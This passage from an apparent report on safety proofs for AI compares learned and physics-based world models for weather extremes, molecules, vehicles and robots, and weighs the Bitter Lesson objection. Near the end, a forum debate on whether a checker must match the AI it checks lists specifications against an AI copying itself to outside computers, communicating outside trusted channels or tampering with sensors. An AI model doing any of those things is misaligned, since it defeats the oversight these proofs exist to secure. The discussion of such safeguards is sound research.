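A test restricted to record-breaking days ignores false alarms. On a score that counts them, the learned models were generally ahead at longer forecast ranges. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. When Biegert and colleagues recalibrated all the forecasts in the same way, they found roughly the same amount of information about extremes in each model.

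For cold and wind, however, HRES forecast about as many records as occurred, so overprediction can't explain its smaller errors. It still missed far fewer records than the learned models did. For wind, it missed 62% of records, while the learned models missed 90% to 96%. A forecast of the mean will miss many records, because it predicts one only when the mean itself passes the old limit.

The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored most learned models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data. On a fixed set of heat records in 2020, two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error against ERA5 was 1.42 °C and HRES's was 2.27 °C.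 Against the operational analysis, the errors were 1.40 °C for GraphCast and 0.87 °C for HRES. Each model had the smaller error on the dataset it was more closely tied to, and the same was true for cold records. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records with either dataset, so wind is the part of the April result that holds up best.

### Forecasting a range instead of a mean

It is fairer to judge a model by whether it gives a record-breaking outcome a realistic probability. Forecasters estimate that probability with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together represent what might happen. The learned ensembles in these tests keep the different possibilities separate instead of averaging them together.

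Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. They examined forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The learned ensembles also gave better probabilities, and the total number of records they predicted was close to the number that occurred.

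Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust its mean and spread for each place and forecast length. With this correction, only 9–16% of records lay above every member, as few as for WeatherNext 2. Much of the gap therefore came from an ensemble that was too narrow and too cool, and the physical equations may not be at fault. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its probabilities remained worse than those of the learned models.

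The size of the lead again depends on the reference data. ERA5 had 622,799 records in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and at three days ahead the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities of records. As a tiebreaker, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again did better, but by a smaller margin than before, with 50–52% of station records lying above all their members, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses arise because a thermometer measures temperature at one point, while a forecast gives an average over a grid cell.

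Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned weather ensembles on forecasts of heat, cold and wind up to ten days ahead. Their main score covers the part of the forecast beyond the old record and counts both misses and false alarms. For two-day forecasts scored at the record boundary, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. For wind, three were 16–19% better and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

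They then moved the threshold further out, to two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes beyond the record. The advantage for heat rose to 55–62%. This is weak evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 observations (one place at one time) were that hot, and most of the improvement came from days without such heat. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, so a model could gain a lot by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The evidence for cold is better. On the 203 observations beyond the same threshold, WeatherNext 2's average error in the tail was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. For wind, the gains shrank with distance from the record and with forecast length. Two of the three models that had led were nearly 5% worse at the furthest threshold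 ten days ahead.

The newest models have a similar advantage near tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 cyclones and reports that two operational learned ensembles improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near the cyclones than over the whole globe.

Messori and colleagues nevertheless concluded in November that physics-based models still predict record-breaking events better than learned models do. Their review covers 73 peer-reviewed papers and no preprints, so it rests mainly on the April study and on individual cases, almost all of which concern single forecasts of the mean. For heat and cold, the October results are the better guide to current models. Neither group claims to have shown that learned models can extrapolate without limit, and Wessel and colleagues explicitly say that the models may not be able to.

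### Is a local record new to the model?

London reached 40 °C for the first time in July 2022, but that temperature is common on summer afternoons in Baghdad. Global training data includes many cases of such heat, so a network trained on it may need little extrapolation to forecast 40 °C in London. Researchers can check this by retraining the network without the similar cases.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. Gray swans are physically possible events so rare that the records contain none. The researchers removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly those with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they trained another version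 with a quarter removed at random but all strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different starting weights.

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Models trained on strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, if somewhat too weakly, while the pressures forecast by models trained without them barely fell below 980. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than anything in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few of their runs did reach 970, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down. The choice of score can't explain this failure to extrapolate, since the same architecture and training method succeeded when the training data included strong storms.

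Testing could miss this failure, because the models trained without strong cyclones were just as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker storms, and they forecast the storms' tracks about equally well. Their forecasts also contained no sign that the intensity was wrong.

The researchers also removed strong cyclones from the training data one ocean at a time. A model trained without those in the western Pacific, but with those from elsewhere, still forecast intensification there, with pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many storms. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data, so some of what the network learned in one ocean applied to another. The network did not learn to forecast strong tropical cyclones from the deep low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes, which were in every version's training data. Those systems get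 their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat of condensing water, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) call this kind of transfer *translocation* and test it on a real storm. In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 50. The researchers then continued GraphCast's training on data altered so that similar storms elsewhere never produced more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours, but left the data for Dubai unchanged. Afterwards, the model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, but only slightly more than 30 millimetres of rain.

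This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai draw on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't have extrapolated. The altered data trained it to limit rainfall from storms of this type to 30 millimetres, whereas the cyclone experiment only left storms out. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms would be a cleaner test, but it was too expensive. The physics-based model also forecast the Dubai rain quite accurately.

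At least one result points the other way. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a network that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld the longest and most intense storms from training, and the network still produced many storms in that range. Generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting one from today's weather, but the result suggests that the failure on cyclones may not apply to every architecture and every kind of event.

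The records in the October studies probably include some events that were new only to one place and others that were new everywhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are local and can't separate the two. Until someone repeats the withholding experiment with a current ensemble, the ensemble's success on records could come from extrapolation, translocation or both.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong gravity

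One explanation for these failures is that a network can predict well without learning the law that produces the data. Sun and colleagues checked for such a law in the cyclone experiment. Above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the wind around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V,

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, g gravity and f the effect of the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is what balances it. The ERA5 cyclones obey this relation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and training on strong cyclones made no noticeable difference. The version that forecast the storms' intensity well was no more faithful to the law than the version that failed.

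Planetary motion is a simpler case because its law is a single formula. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for a short formula that reproduced its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula they recovered made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

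A network can predict a planet's orbit well without learning the force law because an undisturbed planet stays on an ellipse, and a few past positions are enough to determine which one. It can continue the curve without representing any force, much as Kepler described the orbits before Newton explained them. But if a rocket pushes the planet off its ellipse, its old positions no longer determine its path, though the force law still does. The same problem arises when a controller acts on a system, because its actions are also interventions.

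*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to missing inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a network's design or training that favour some solutions over others. Treating positions as continuous numbers instead of separate symbols, and adding noise to the inputs during training, produced a transformer that fitted ellipses properly. To get something like Newton's forces, the researchers also had to restrict its input to the most recent positions, which stopped it from relying on the shape of the whole orbit. These assumptions are general and don't contain the law of gravitation. But the researchers could tell when the network had found the law because they already knew it, and nobody has an equivalent law for checking a model of a power grid full of batteries and human customers.

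Models that generate video have a harder task, because they have to find the moving objects as well as the law. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained such models on simple simulated scenes of balls that move and collide under exact mechanics. The models predicted the motion almost perfectly within the range of sizes and speeds in the training videos. Outside that range they failed, and using larger models with more data barely helped. In one test, all the training videos showed fast balls, some moving left and some right. Given the opening frames of a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes continued with a ball moving left, as if it had switched to the nearest training example. These models were small by today's standards, so the experiment doesn't show how a current video model would do. It is still useful because the researchers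 knew exactly what was in the training data, which is rarely true of a commercial model.

### What average extrapolation is worth to a proof

If a verifier used the range of WeatherNext 2's ensemble as its set of possible next states, the model would have been unsound for 9–17% of the heat records in 2022, or about half of them according to station measurements. The physics-based ensemble would have done worse. Forecasting better than other models is therefore not enough to make either kind of model a suitable verification target.

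The reason a forecast is too low also matters little for a safety proof. If GraphCast predicts 39 °C and the day reaches 42 °C, the power grid is 3 degrees hotter than planned, whether the cause is a soft ceiling on the model's predictions or the fact that it forecasts an average. A forecast of the mean can't serve as a bound without an added margin. Engineers could base that margin on past errors, but these models' errors grew as temperatures went further beyond the record, and nobody knows how far the next record will exceed the current one. The conformal bounds described earlier have the same limitation, since a record-breaking summer is not exchangeable with the summers before it.

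An alternative is to use the learned model only in conditions covered by its training data and hand over to a backup controller elsewhere. This requires a test for whether conditions are covered. The simplest test compares each variable with its range in the training set, and the weather experiments show that it can both accept conditions where a model fails and reject conditions where it works. The FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones still had many pressures below 988 hectopascals in their training data, from the middle latitudes, so a check against the global range would have accepted the storms on which they failed. A check against the local range would have rejected the Dubai rain, which GraphCast predicted almost correctly. The test has to cover combinations of variables, and an atmosphere has far too many to check. A braking car has only a gap and a speed, so engineers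 can cover every combination with measurements and restrict a learned model to the region they covered, provided that friction and everything else they didn't vary stays within the test conditions.

Physical models are not automatically more reliable outside their data, since their fitted parts can fail in the same way. But people can often say which part might fail and replace its constant with a range, such as 6 to 8 m/s² for braking deceleration. Learned weather models have no such constant for the maximum intensity of a storm. Zhang et al. and Sun et al. both suggest, among other remedies, training on extreme events simulated by physical models, which would let the learned models pick up the physical law from the data.

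Better average forecasts are still useful for the decisions that a proof leaves open. An AI system that runs a power grid could use WeatherNext 2 to decide which generators to start tomorrow, while its safety proof requires enough reserve capacity for any temperature up to 5 degrees above the local record. The forecast would make the grid cheaper to run on most days. The proof would depend on the 5-degree margin, which a meteorologist could challenge as too low.

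## How far are learned models ahead of hand-built ones?

In weather forecasting, learned models are more accurate on average than physics-based ones and run at least 10,000 times faster. The comparison is less simple in other fields, because a model may predict more accurately, run faster, cover more kinds of situation or take less work to build, and few models do better on every count. The size of the lead matters for safety proofs because developers are unlikely to adopt a system with a safety proof if it is much less useful than its rivals.

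### Molecules

A molecular simulation computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats. Quantum calculations, which approximate how the electrons behave, give the most accurate forces but are extremely slow. A classical force field, the hand-built alternative, treats bonds roughly as springs and atoms as charged balls, with constants that chemists have tuned for decades. A learned interatomic potential is a neural network trained to reproduce the quantum forces.

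*Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch* (Blanco-González, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of model with quantum calculations for 800 small molecules. The paper's model, Garnet, is a hybrid in which a neural network chooses the constants and a classical formula computes the forces. Espaloma is an earlier model of this type.

| Model | Type | Median force error (kJ/mol per nm) |
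|---|---|---|
| OpenFF 2.2.1 | Classical | 1,104 |
| Espaloma | Classical formula, constants from a network | 522 |
| Garnet | Classical formula, constants from a network | 398 |
| MACE-OFF23 | Learned potential | 40 |

The learned potential's error is about one twenty-eighth of the classical force field's. The learned potential was trained on some of the test cases, which makes its error look smaller than it would on new cases, but probably not by enough to explain a gap this large.

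Hand-built models are ahead on speed, however. Müllender, Hess and Lindahl (2026), in *Enabling Biomolecular Simulations with Neural Network Potentials in GROMACS*, simulated a small peptide in water. With a hand-built classical force field throughout, a day of computing covered 941 nanoseconds. When a neural network modelled the peptide and the water stayed classical, a day covered 42 nanoseconds. Networks are still about 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than quantum calculations.

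Drug designers mostly want to know how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and learned models are barely ahead at predicting this. In *Evaluating Electrostatic Embedding MLIP/MM for Relative Binding Free Energy Calculations*, Farr and De Fabritiis (2026) compared a classical force field with a hybrid that uses a neural network for the drug molecule and a classical force field for the rest. They tested five proteins. For one, the hybrid reduced the typical error from 0.86 to 0.45 kcal/mol, which at room temperature reduces the error in relative binding strength from a factor of about 4 to about 2. For the other four, both methods had errors of 1.0 to 1.5 kcal/mol, a factor of 5 to 13. Both researchers have interests in the company behind the network, which makes these mostly neutral results more believable.

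This may be partly because the hybrids keep classical formulas for much of the interaction between drug and protein. Chemists tune a force field's constants to work together, so replacing some can leave the rest poorly matched to the replacements. When Müllender and colleagues used a network for a bound molecule alone, the molecule tended to leave its usual position in the protein. It stayed in place when the network also covered the surrounding parts of the protein.

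Learned potentials are more clearly ahead in the variety of materials they can model. According to Müllender and colleagues, they are already the standard choice in materials science because no classical force field works across a broad range of materials.

Their breadth comes from training on a huge number of quantum calculations. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of more than 140 million calculations, which took billions of hours on processor cores. Training one large potential, UMA-M, took 129,024 hours on graphics processors, or almost 15 years on a single one. *DPA4* (2026) reports lower errors than a later version of UMA-M on one part of OMol25, with a far smaller network and less than a tenth of the training computation reported for the original UMA-M. Training is therefore starting to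 need less computation, but producing the quantum data still takes a great deal.

### Vehicles and robots

In *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, Zhou and Köhler (2026) fitted several models to recordings from a real autonomous Indy car. Race cars have few moving parts, and engineers have studied their tyres for decades. The table gives each model's mean squared one-step prediction error, in thousandths.

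| Model | Training data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 0.32 | 3.25 |
| Physical model with 16 fitted constants | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Physical model plus learned correction | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Physical model, constants adjusted by a network | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The black-box network beat the purely physical model on the data it was trained on, but on new data its squared error was eight times the physical model's, which makes its typical error just under three times as large. Zhou and Köhler limited the network's internal state to three numbers, to match the physical models, and acknowledge that a larger state might help. *Physics-informed Deep Mixture-of-Koopmans Vehicle Dynamics Model with Dual-branch Encoder* (2026) cites other experiments in which networks often outperformed physical models of cars.

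The ranking also depends on how far ahead the models predict. On a small drone, *NanoBench* (2026) found that a physical model was the most accurate one step ahead but diverged after about 15 steps. Over 50 steps, the average position error was about 9 centimetres for a physical model with a learned correction and 11 to 12 centimetres for two networks without physics. A hand-built model can also run slower than a neural network, as the physical model did in the *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025) despite having no trained parameters.

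Learned models gain an advantage when the machine changes. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compares a learned model of walking robots with a physical simulation built from each robot's specifications. The simulation is almost exact when the robot matches its specifications. After even a mild loss of motor torque or a small added load, the simulation's error rises steeply, while the learned model can adjust because it uses the robot's recent motion. Engineers can also re-estimate a physical model's constants during operation, so the simulation's weakness comes more from its fixed constants than from its use of physics.

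Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on a real crane in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*. They trained networks on data from MuJoCo, a hand-built physics simulator, while varying properties such as motor strength. Over short horizons, the networks predicted the real crane's behavior more accurately than the calibrated simulator did, but they depended on the hand-built model for all their training data.

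Better predictions don't guarantee a better controller. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, re-examined Li, Krause and Hutter's four-legged robot model, which gave uncertainty estimates that were too small. Its developers report training it on 6 million steps, about 33 hours of movement. Singh briefly trained 18 copies further on data from another physics simulation. All 18 then predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet controllers trained inside 13 of the copies failed in the simulation, while controllers trained inside the original walked. Singh built the test simulation by hand and used no real robot, so the exact count means little, but the result is a reason not to rank world models by short-range accuracy alone.

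### Driving scenes and games

Video world models, which predict camera images, cover a far wider range of scenes than hand-built driving simulators because nobody has to model every street, lorry and shadow by hand, but they are weaker on mechanics. *VehDyn* (2026) tested 12 of them against CarSim, a detailed hand-built model of vehicle dynamics, on 10,080 combinations of vehicle, road grip, manoeuvre, speed, scene and lighting. Ten came within 20% of CarSim on the path the car followed. None reached 92% of CarSim's score on dynamic consistency, which measures whether the car moves as its mechanics require. How realistic a video looked was only weakly related to how realistically the car moved.

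This comparison treated the hand-built model's output as the truth, so the learned model could not score better. A test against recordings of real cars could show a different gap. Still, a model that renders a convincing skid but gets the stopping distance wrong is a poor basis for a proof about braking.

For control from images alone, there is often no hand-built model to compare with. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a world model from an agent's own experience and trains the agent inside it. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples, using a model of about 200 million parameters. DreamerV3 was not given the game's own program, which is an exact formal model of Minecraft, and no such program exists for a kitchen or a building site.

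### From competitive models to provable ones

The lead of learned models matters less if verifiers can handle the leading models, but most of these are currently far too large to verify. The first two models in this table come from the verification work described earlier, and people use the others to make predictions.

| World model | What it predicts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Drone benchmark, 2026 competition | Motion in a vertical plane | 275 |
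| Camera surrogate for the braking car | Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 29,000 |
| DPA4 | Forces on atoms | 0.48–25 million |
| Four-legged robot model | Joint and body motion | 2 million |
| DreamerV3 | Game images and rewards | 200 million |
| UMA-M | Forces on atoms | 1.4 billion (50 million active at once) |
| Genie (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Playable video | 11 billion |
| Cosmos (Nvidia, 2025) | Video of physical scenes | Up to 14 billion |

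Cosmos has almost 500,000 times as many parameters as the camera surrogate, while the robot model has only about 70 times as many. Even the surrogate's proof was incomplete. But parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a model is to verify, since verifiers have conclusively checked properties of a single pass through a network with 138 million parameters.

The number of variables is a harder obstacle to overcome. The robot's state has 45 variables, and the model takes 1,824 numbers as input: the last 32 states and the 12 joint commands for each. Dividing the range of each of the 45 state variables into 100 parts gives 10⁹⁰ boxes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No verifier could check them one by one, so a proof would have to use some structure in the dynamics.

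Shrinking the network helps only with the parameter count. Much smaller networks can be nearly as good. On a leaderboard for discovering new materials, a DPA4 model with 1.1 million parameters scored 0.782, while one with 25.2 million scored 0.842. But compression may do damage that a test of short-term predictions doesn't reveal. Singh measured how much better robot models predicted than a forecast that nothing will change. After losing the smallest 30% of their weights, the models kept 90% of this advantage when predicting one step ahead, but only 39% when predicting two seconds ahead. Brief retraining restored the advantage.

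Hand-built models can also be too large for a verifier. CHARMM36, a widely used force field, has 143,623 parameters in one common software package, and a simulated protein has thousands of atoms. The race car model, by contrast, has only 16 constants, is readable, and is more accurate on new data than the black-box network, so a developer who proves safety relative to it gives up little accuracy. Accuracy and proof conflict most for camera images and open-ended scenes, where learned models are largest and have the greatest advantage in breadth.

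### Would anyone deploy the provable system?

Suppose two companies run delivery robots in the same city. One has a safety proof but makes half as many deliveries, because its verifier rejects any plan it can't prove safe. Customers will probably choose the other company until there is a serious accident, and the first company's investors may not wait that long. If AI developers face the same choice, proofs could become available without making the most widely used systems safer. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has none, and their proposal depends heavily on this.

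Requiring a safety proof sacrifices less performance than the gap in average accuracy between the two world models suggests, because the AI system can plan with the best learned model available and use the provable one only to check its plans. The system then loses only the value of the good plans that the check rejects.

For the braking car, this loss of performance can be small. Suppose that an accurate learned model predicts a deceleration of 7.8 to 8 m/s² on today's road, while the verifier allows for anything from 6 to 8. At 20 m/s, the car could safely start braking 25.6 metres before an obstacle, but the verifier makes it start at 33.3 metres, about 0.4 seconds earlier, which few passengers would notice. If the verifier also has to allow for ice, the loss becomes too large to accept. The width of the verifier's range determines the loss, and a better average forecast from the planner's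 model does not narrow that range.

Competition also affects the assumptions. A company that assumes its cars can decelerate at 8 m/s² or more can let them brake later than a rival that assumes 6 or more, and both can advertise a proof. A regulator can set the same range for every company if the range is written in the model, but this would be much harder for assumptions implicit in a network's weights.

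Law can change which systems are competitive. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the later failure rate was below 0.4% per decade, an improvement they credit to a deeper theory of engineering. They argue that once developers must supply quantitative safety assessments, society can set a maximum level of risk. An unproved system may then be kept off the market, however low its price. Such a limit works best within one jurisdiction and for products that need approval, and less well for software that anyone can run from abroad.

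### When a small model is enough

The scheme's defender argued in the forum debate that a proof's world model has to predict only the variables in the specification. If so, the proof takes less work. Dalrymple and colleagues say the level of detail required depends on the specification and on where the system operates. In The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber gives the example of an AI system for power infrastructure whose plans must stay within set tolerances. The model for such a proof must include loads, line capacities and their limits, but not people's reasons for using electricity.

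A small model can also be enough to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area. The controller in *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025) uses a bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one, and adds a learned correction. It uses the bicycle model instead of a detailed simulation because the bicycle model is easier to analyse and accurate enough for gentle to moderate cornering.

A model can also be too simple for its specification. *SceneFactory* (2026) trained a driving controller on an even simpler bicycle model, without sideways slip or suspension. The controller succeeded in every test on that model but in only 47.3% of tests in a fuller physics engine. One remedy is to restrict the car to conditions where the simple model is accurate. If the model is accurate up to a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must keep its turning radius to at least v²/a = 100 metres.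 It has to slow down for sharper bends, which is acceptable for a delivery van but not for a race car.

For other tasks, a short specification still requires a detailed model. "The robot never falls" covers a single event, but a fall can begin at any of 12 joints or with one misplaced foot. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system for medical research could have a limit on how harmful its molecules are. Checking that limit may require predicting how a molecule binds to many proteins. For four of the five proteins that Farr and De Fabritiis tested, both kinds of model were typically wrong by a factor of 5 or more. A verifier that allowed for errors that large would reject many useful drugs.

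Chatbot advice is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust definition of "harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model, because the harm can depend on almost any fact about the person and their circumstances. A narrow model can't replace a broad one for this task, and nobody has hand-built a model that is nearly broad enough.

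## Does the bitter lesson rule out hand-built formal models?

Learned models outperform hand-built ones in some fields and do worse in others, but many AI researchers expect them to eventually do better everywhere. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If its lesson extends to world models, a hand-built formal model is a poor basis for a safety proof, because learned models will soon predict far better.

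### From chess to world models

Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed rely on what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but then their progress levels off, while methods that can use the extra computation keep improving. Sutton names two such methods, search (examining many possibilities) and learning.

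The essay has four main cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods that can discover such things.

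"The Bitter Lesson" doesn't discuss safety proofs, so the objection to formal models needs further steps. A hand-built formal model encodes human knowledge about the world. If the gains from building in such knowledge always level off, the model will fall increasingly behind learned ones. A safety proof based on it will then either rest on false predictions or allow for so much error that the AI system becomes too cautious to use.

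However, the chess and Go programs also contained a hand-built formal model. To search, they had to compute the position that follows from each move, using rules supplied by programmers. The human knowledge that proved useless was about which moves are good. In a safety proof, the rules would be the world model, and the planner would judge the moves. Two of Sutton's four cases therefore show search and learning winning *with* an exact, hand-written world model. These cases give formal models only limited support, because people invented the games and could write down all their rules. Moreover, DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of these games and played about as well as its predecessor, which had the rules.

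The essay is also about performance, whereas a safety proof is meant to provide assurance. The premise that braking deceleration lies between 6 and 8 m/s² predicts today's braking less precisely than a good network would, and extra computation will never improve it. But the proof still holds if the premise goes unchanged for decades, as long as it stays true. Better learned models hurt the proved system only indirectly, if its check rejects so many good plans that customers choose an unproved rival.

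The essay doesn't oppose formal language either. Sutton wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us", and such a method could produce equations or programs. David Dalrymple used the essay this way when planning the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's 2024 thesis quotes Sutton to argue that people can't hard-code a language for describing the world. It instead proposes a *meta-ontology*, a framework for writing ontologies, which list the kinds of things in the world and how they can relate. Differential equations are one such framework, since they can describe both planets and power grids.

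This doesn't fully answer Sutton, because the thesis also requires teams of people to audit the models, so the search can return only models that people can understand. If Sutton is right, this human restriction will make the models less accurate, though the evidence on how much accuracy readable models lose is mixed.

### Brooks's reply and Sutton's later views

A week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that AI researchers had moved the human work elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. They also choose the architecture for each problem and label huge training sets with what they want the network to learn. Brooks gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, so they don't make this mistake.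 In Brooks's view, approaches should be compared by the total resources they use, including human ingenuity, computation and energy.

Learned world models support Brooks's point that machine learning still depends on human work. The weather networks learn from ERA5, which is partly the output of a physical model, and the networks for the crane got all their training data from a hand-built simulator. His argument that slower progress in chips would make ever larger training runs impractical has held up less well, because developers have since made them far larger.

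A commenter on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge that constrains incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do this. A sound over-approximation meets this standard because it rules out only what cannot happen. For example, a true upper limit on how fast pedestrians move leaves a learning system free to discover any real pattern in how they walk.

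Sutton's later statements partly support each side. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he distinguished mathematics, where a system works out the consequences of assumptions, from the empirical world, which it has to learn. In his view, a model of what each action leads to should come from acting and seeing what happens. When Patel asked why AI can't start from human knowledge and scale up from there, Sutton answered that nothing prevents it in principle, but that in practice it has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers get locked into that approach.

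In the same interview, however, Sutton called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and the "soft" reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Only the hard reading would rule out formal models, and Sutton's remark fits the soft one.

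In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton argued that the world is too big to model in advance, not least because it contains other minds as complex as one's own, and that an agent should therefore keep learning its model after deployment (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Sutton has proposed a design for such an agent but can't yet show it at large scale, because networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned before.

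Such an agent would complicate a safety proof, whatever form its world model took. When the model changes in use, the old proof applies only if the new model allows nothing the old one excluded. Narrowing the friction range from 6–8 to 7–8 m/s² therefore leaves the proof valid, but widening it to 5–8 m/s² requires a new one.

### Must the checker be as capable as the AI?

Another objection, which doesn't depend on history, is that a world model may need almost as much intelligence as the AI it checks. The sceptic raised this in the forum debate on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Making the model cautious doesn't solve the problem, because a model that can't tell safe code from code with a hidden security hole has to reject both. The sceptic thought that building a good enough model by hand was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The remaining option is to train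 the model, which produces a network that people can't read.

The sceptic also argued that a world model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would be no use for checking a much more capable AI, even if the model were perfectly readable. The defender agreed that it would be little help with safety proofs, but because most proofs need a detailed model of a narrow subject, and GPT-3's abilities are broad and shallow. A detailed model of the human body, for example, could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the AI that designed the chemical knew many things the model left out.

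The sceptic compared predicting only the safety variables with predicting only the lower-case text of scientific papers, which is just as hard as predicting all text. The defender answered with specifications that need much less knowledge: the AI never copies itself to an outside computer, never communicates outside a trusted channel, or never tampers with a particular sensor. The sceptic accepted that conventional tools can check some outputs, and asked whether a purpose-built world model would add any interesting cases.

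The objection has less force when the consequences of an AI's actions follow from short, exact rules, because people can then use a formal model to check an AI far more capable than they are. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a few pages but give the exact result of any move by any player, however strong. A beginner with enough patience can use them to check a forced checkmate that only a champion could find, by working through every possible reply.

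Computer code is like this, because the definition of a programming language determines what each program does. People still have to specify which behaviour counts as a security hole. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but the AI under test can do it, because checking the proof is much easier. Medicine is different, because nobody knows a short set of rules that determines what a new molecule does to the liver. A medical model must contain the biology, and the sceptic's objection stands until someone builds one that does. The defender thought AI tools could plausibly make this possible in the not-so-distant future.

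### Programs that describe a world

The best reply to both objections is that AI can write the formal model. Progress from hand-built knowledge levels off partly because human experts are scarce and slow. Patel suggested in the interview that once AI can do researchers' work, the supply of hand-crafted solutions will grow along with computation. Sutton was doubtful, noting that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had improved by using no human knowledge.

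Researchers have tried the idea on a small scale with *code world models*, programs that calculate the next state from the current state and an action. As *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains, a language model writes the program, but the predictions come from running it. The finished world model is therefore formal, even though a neural network wrote it.

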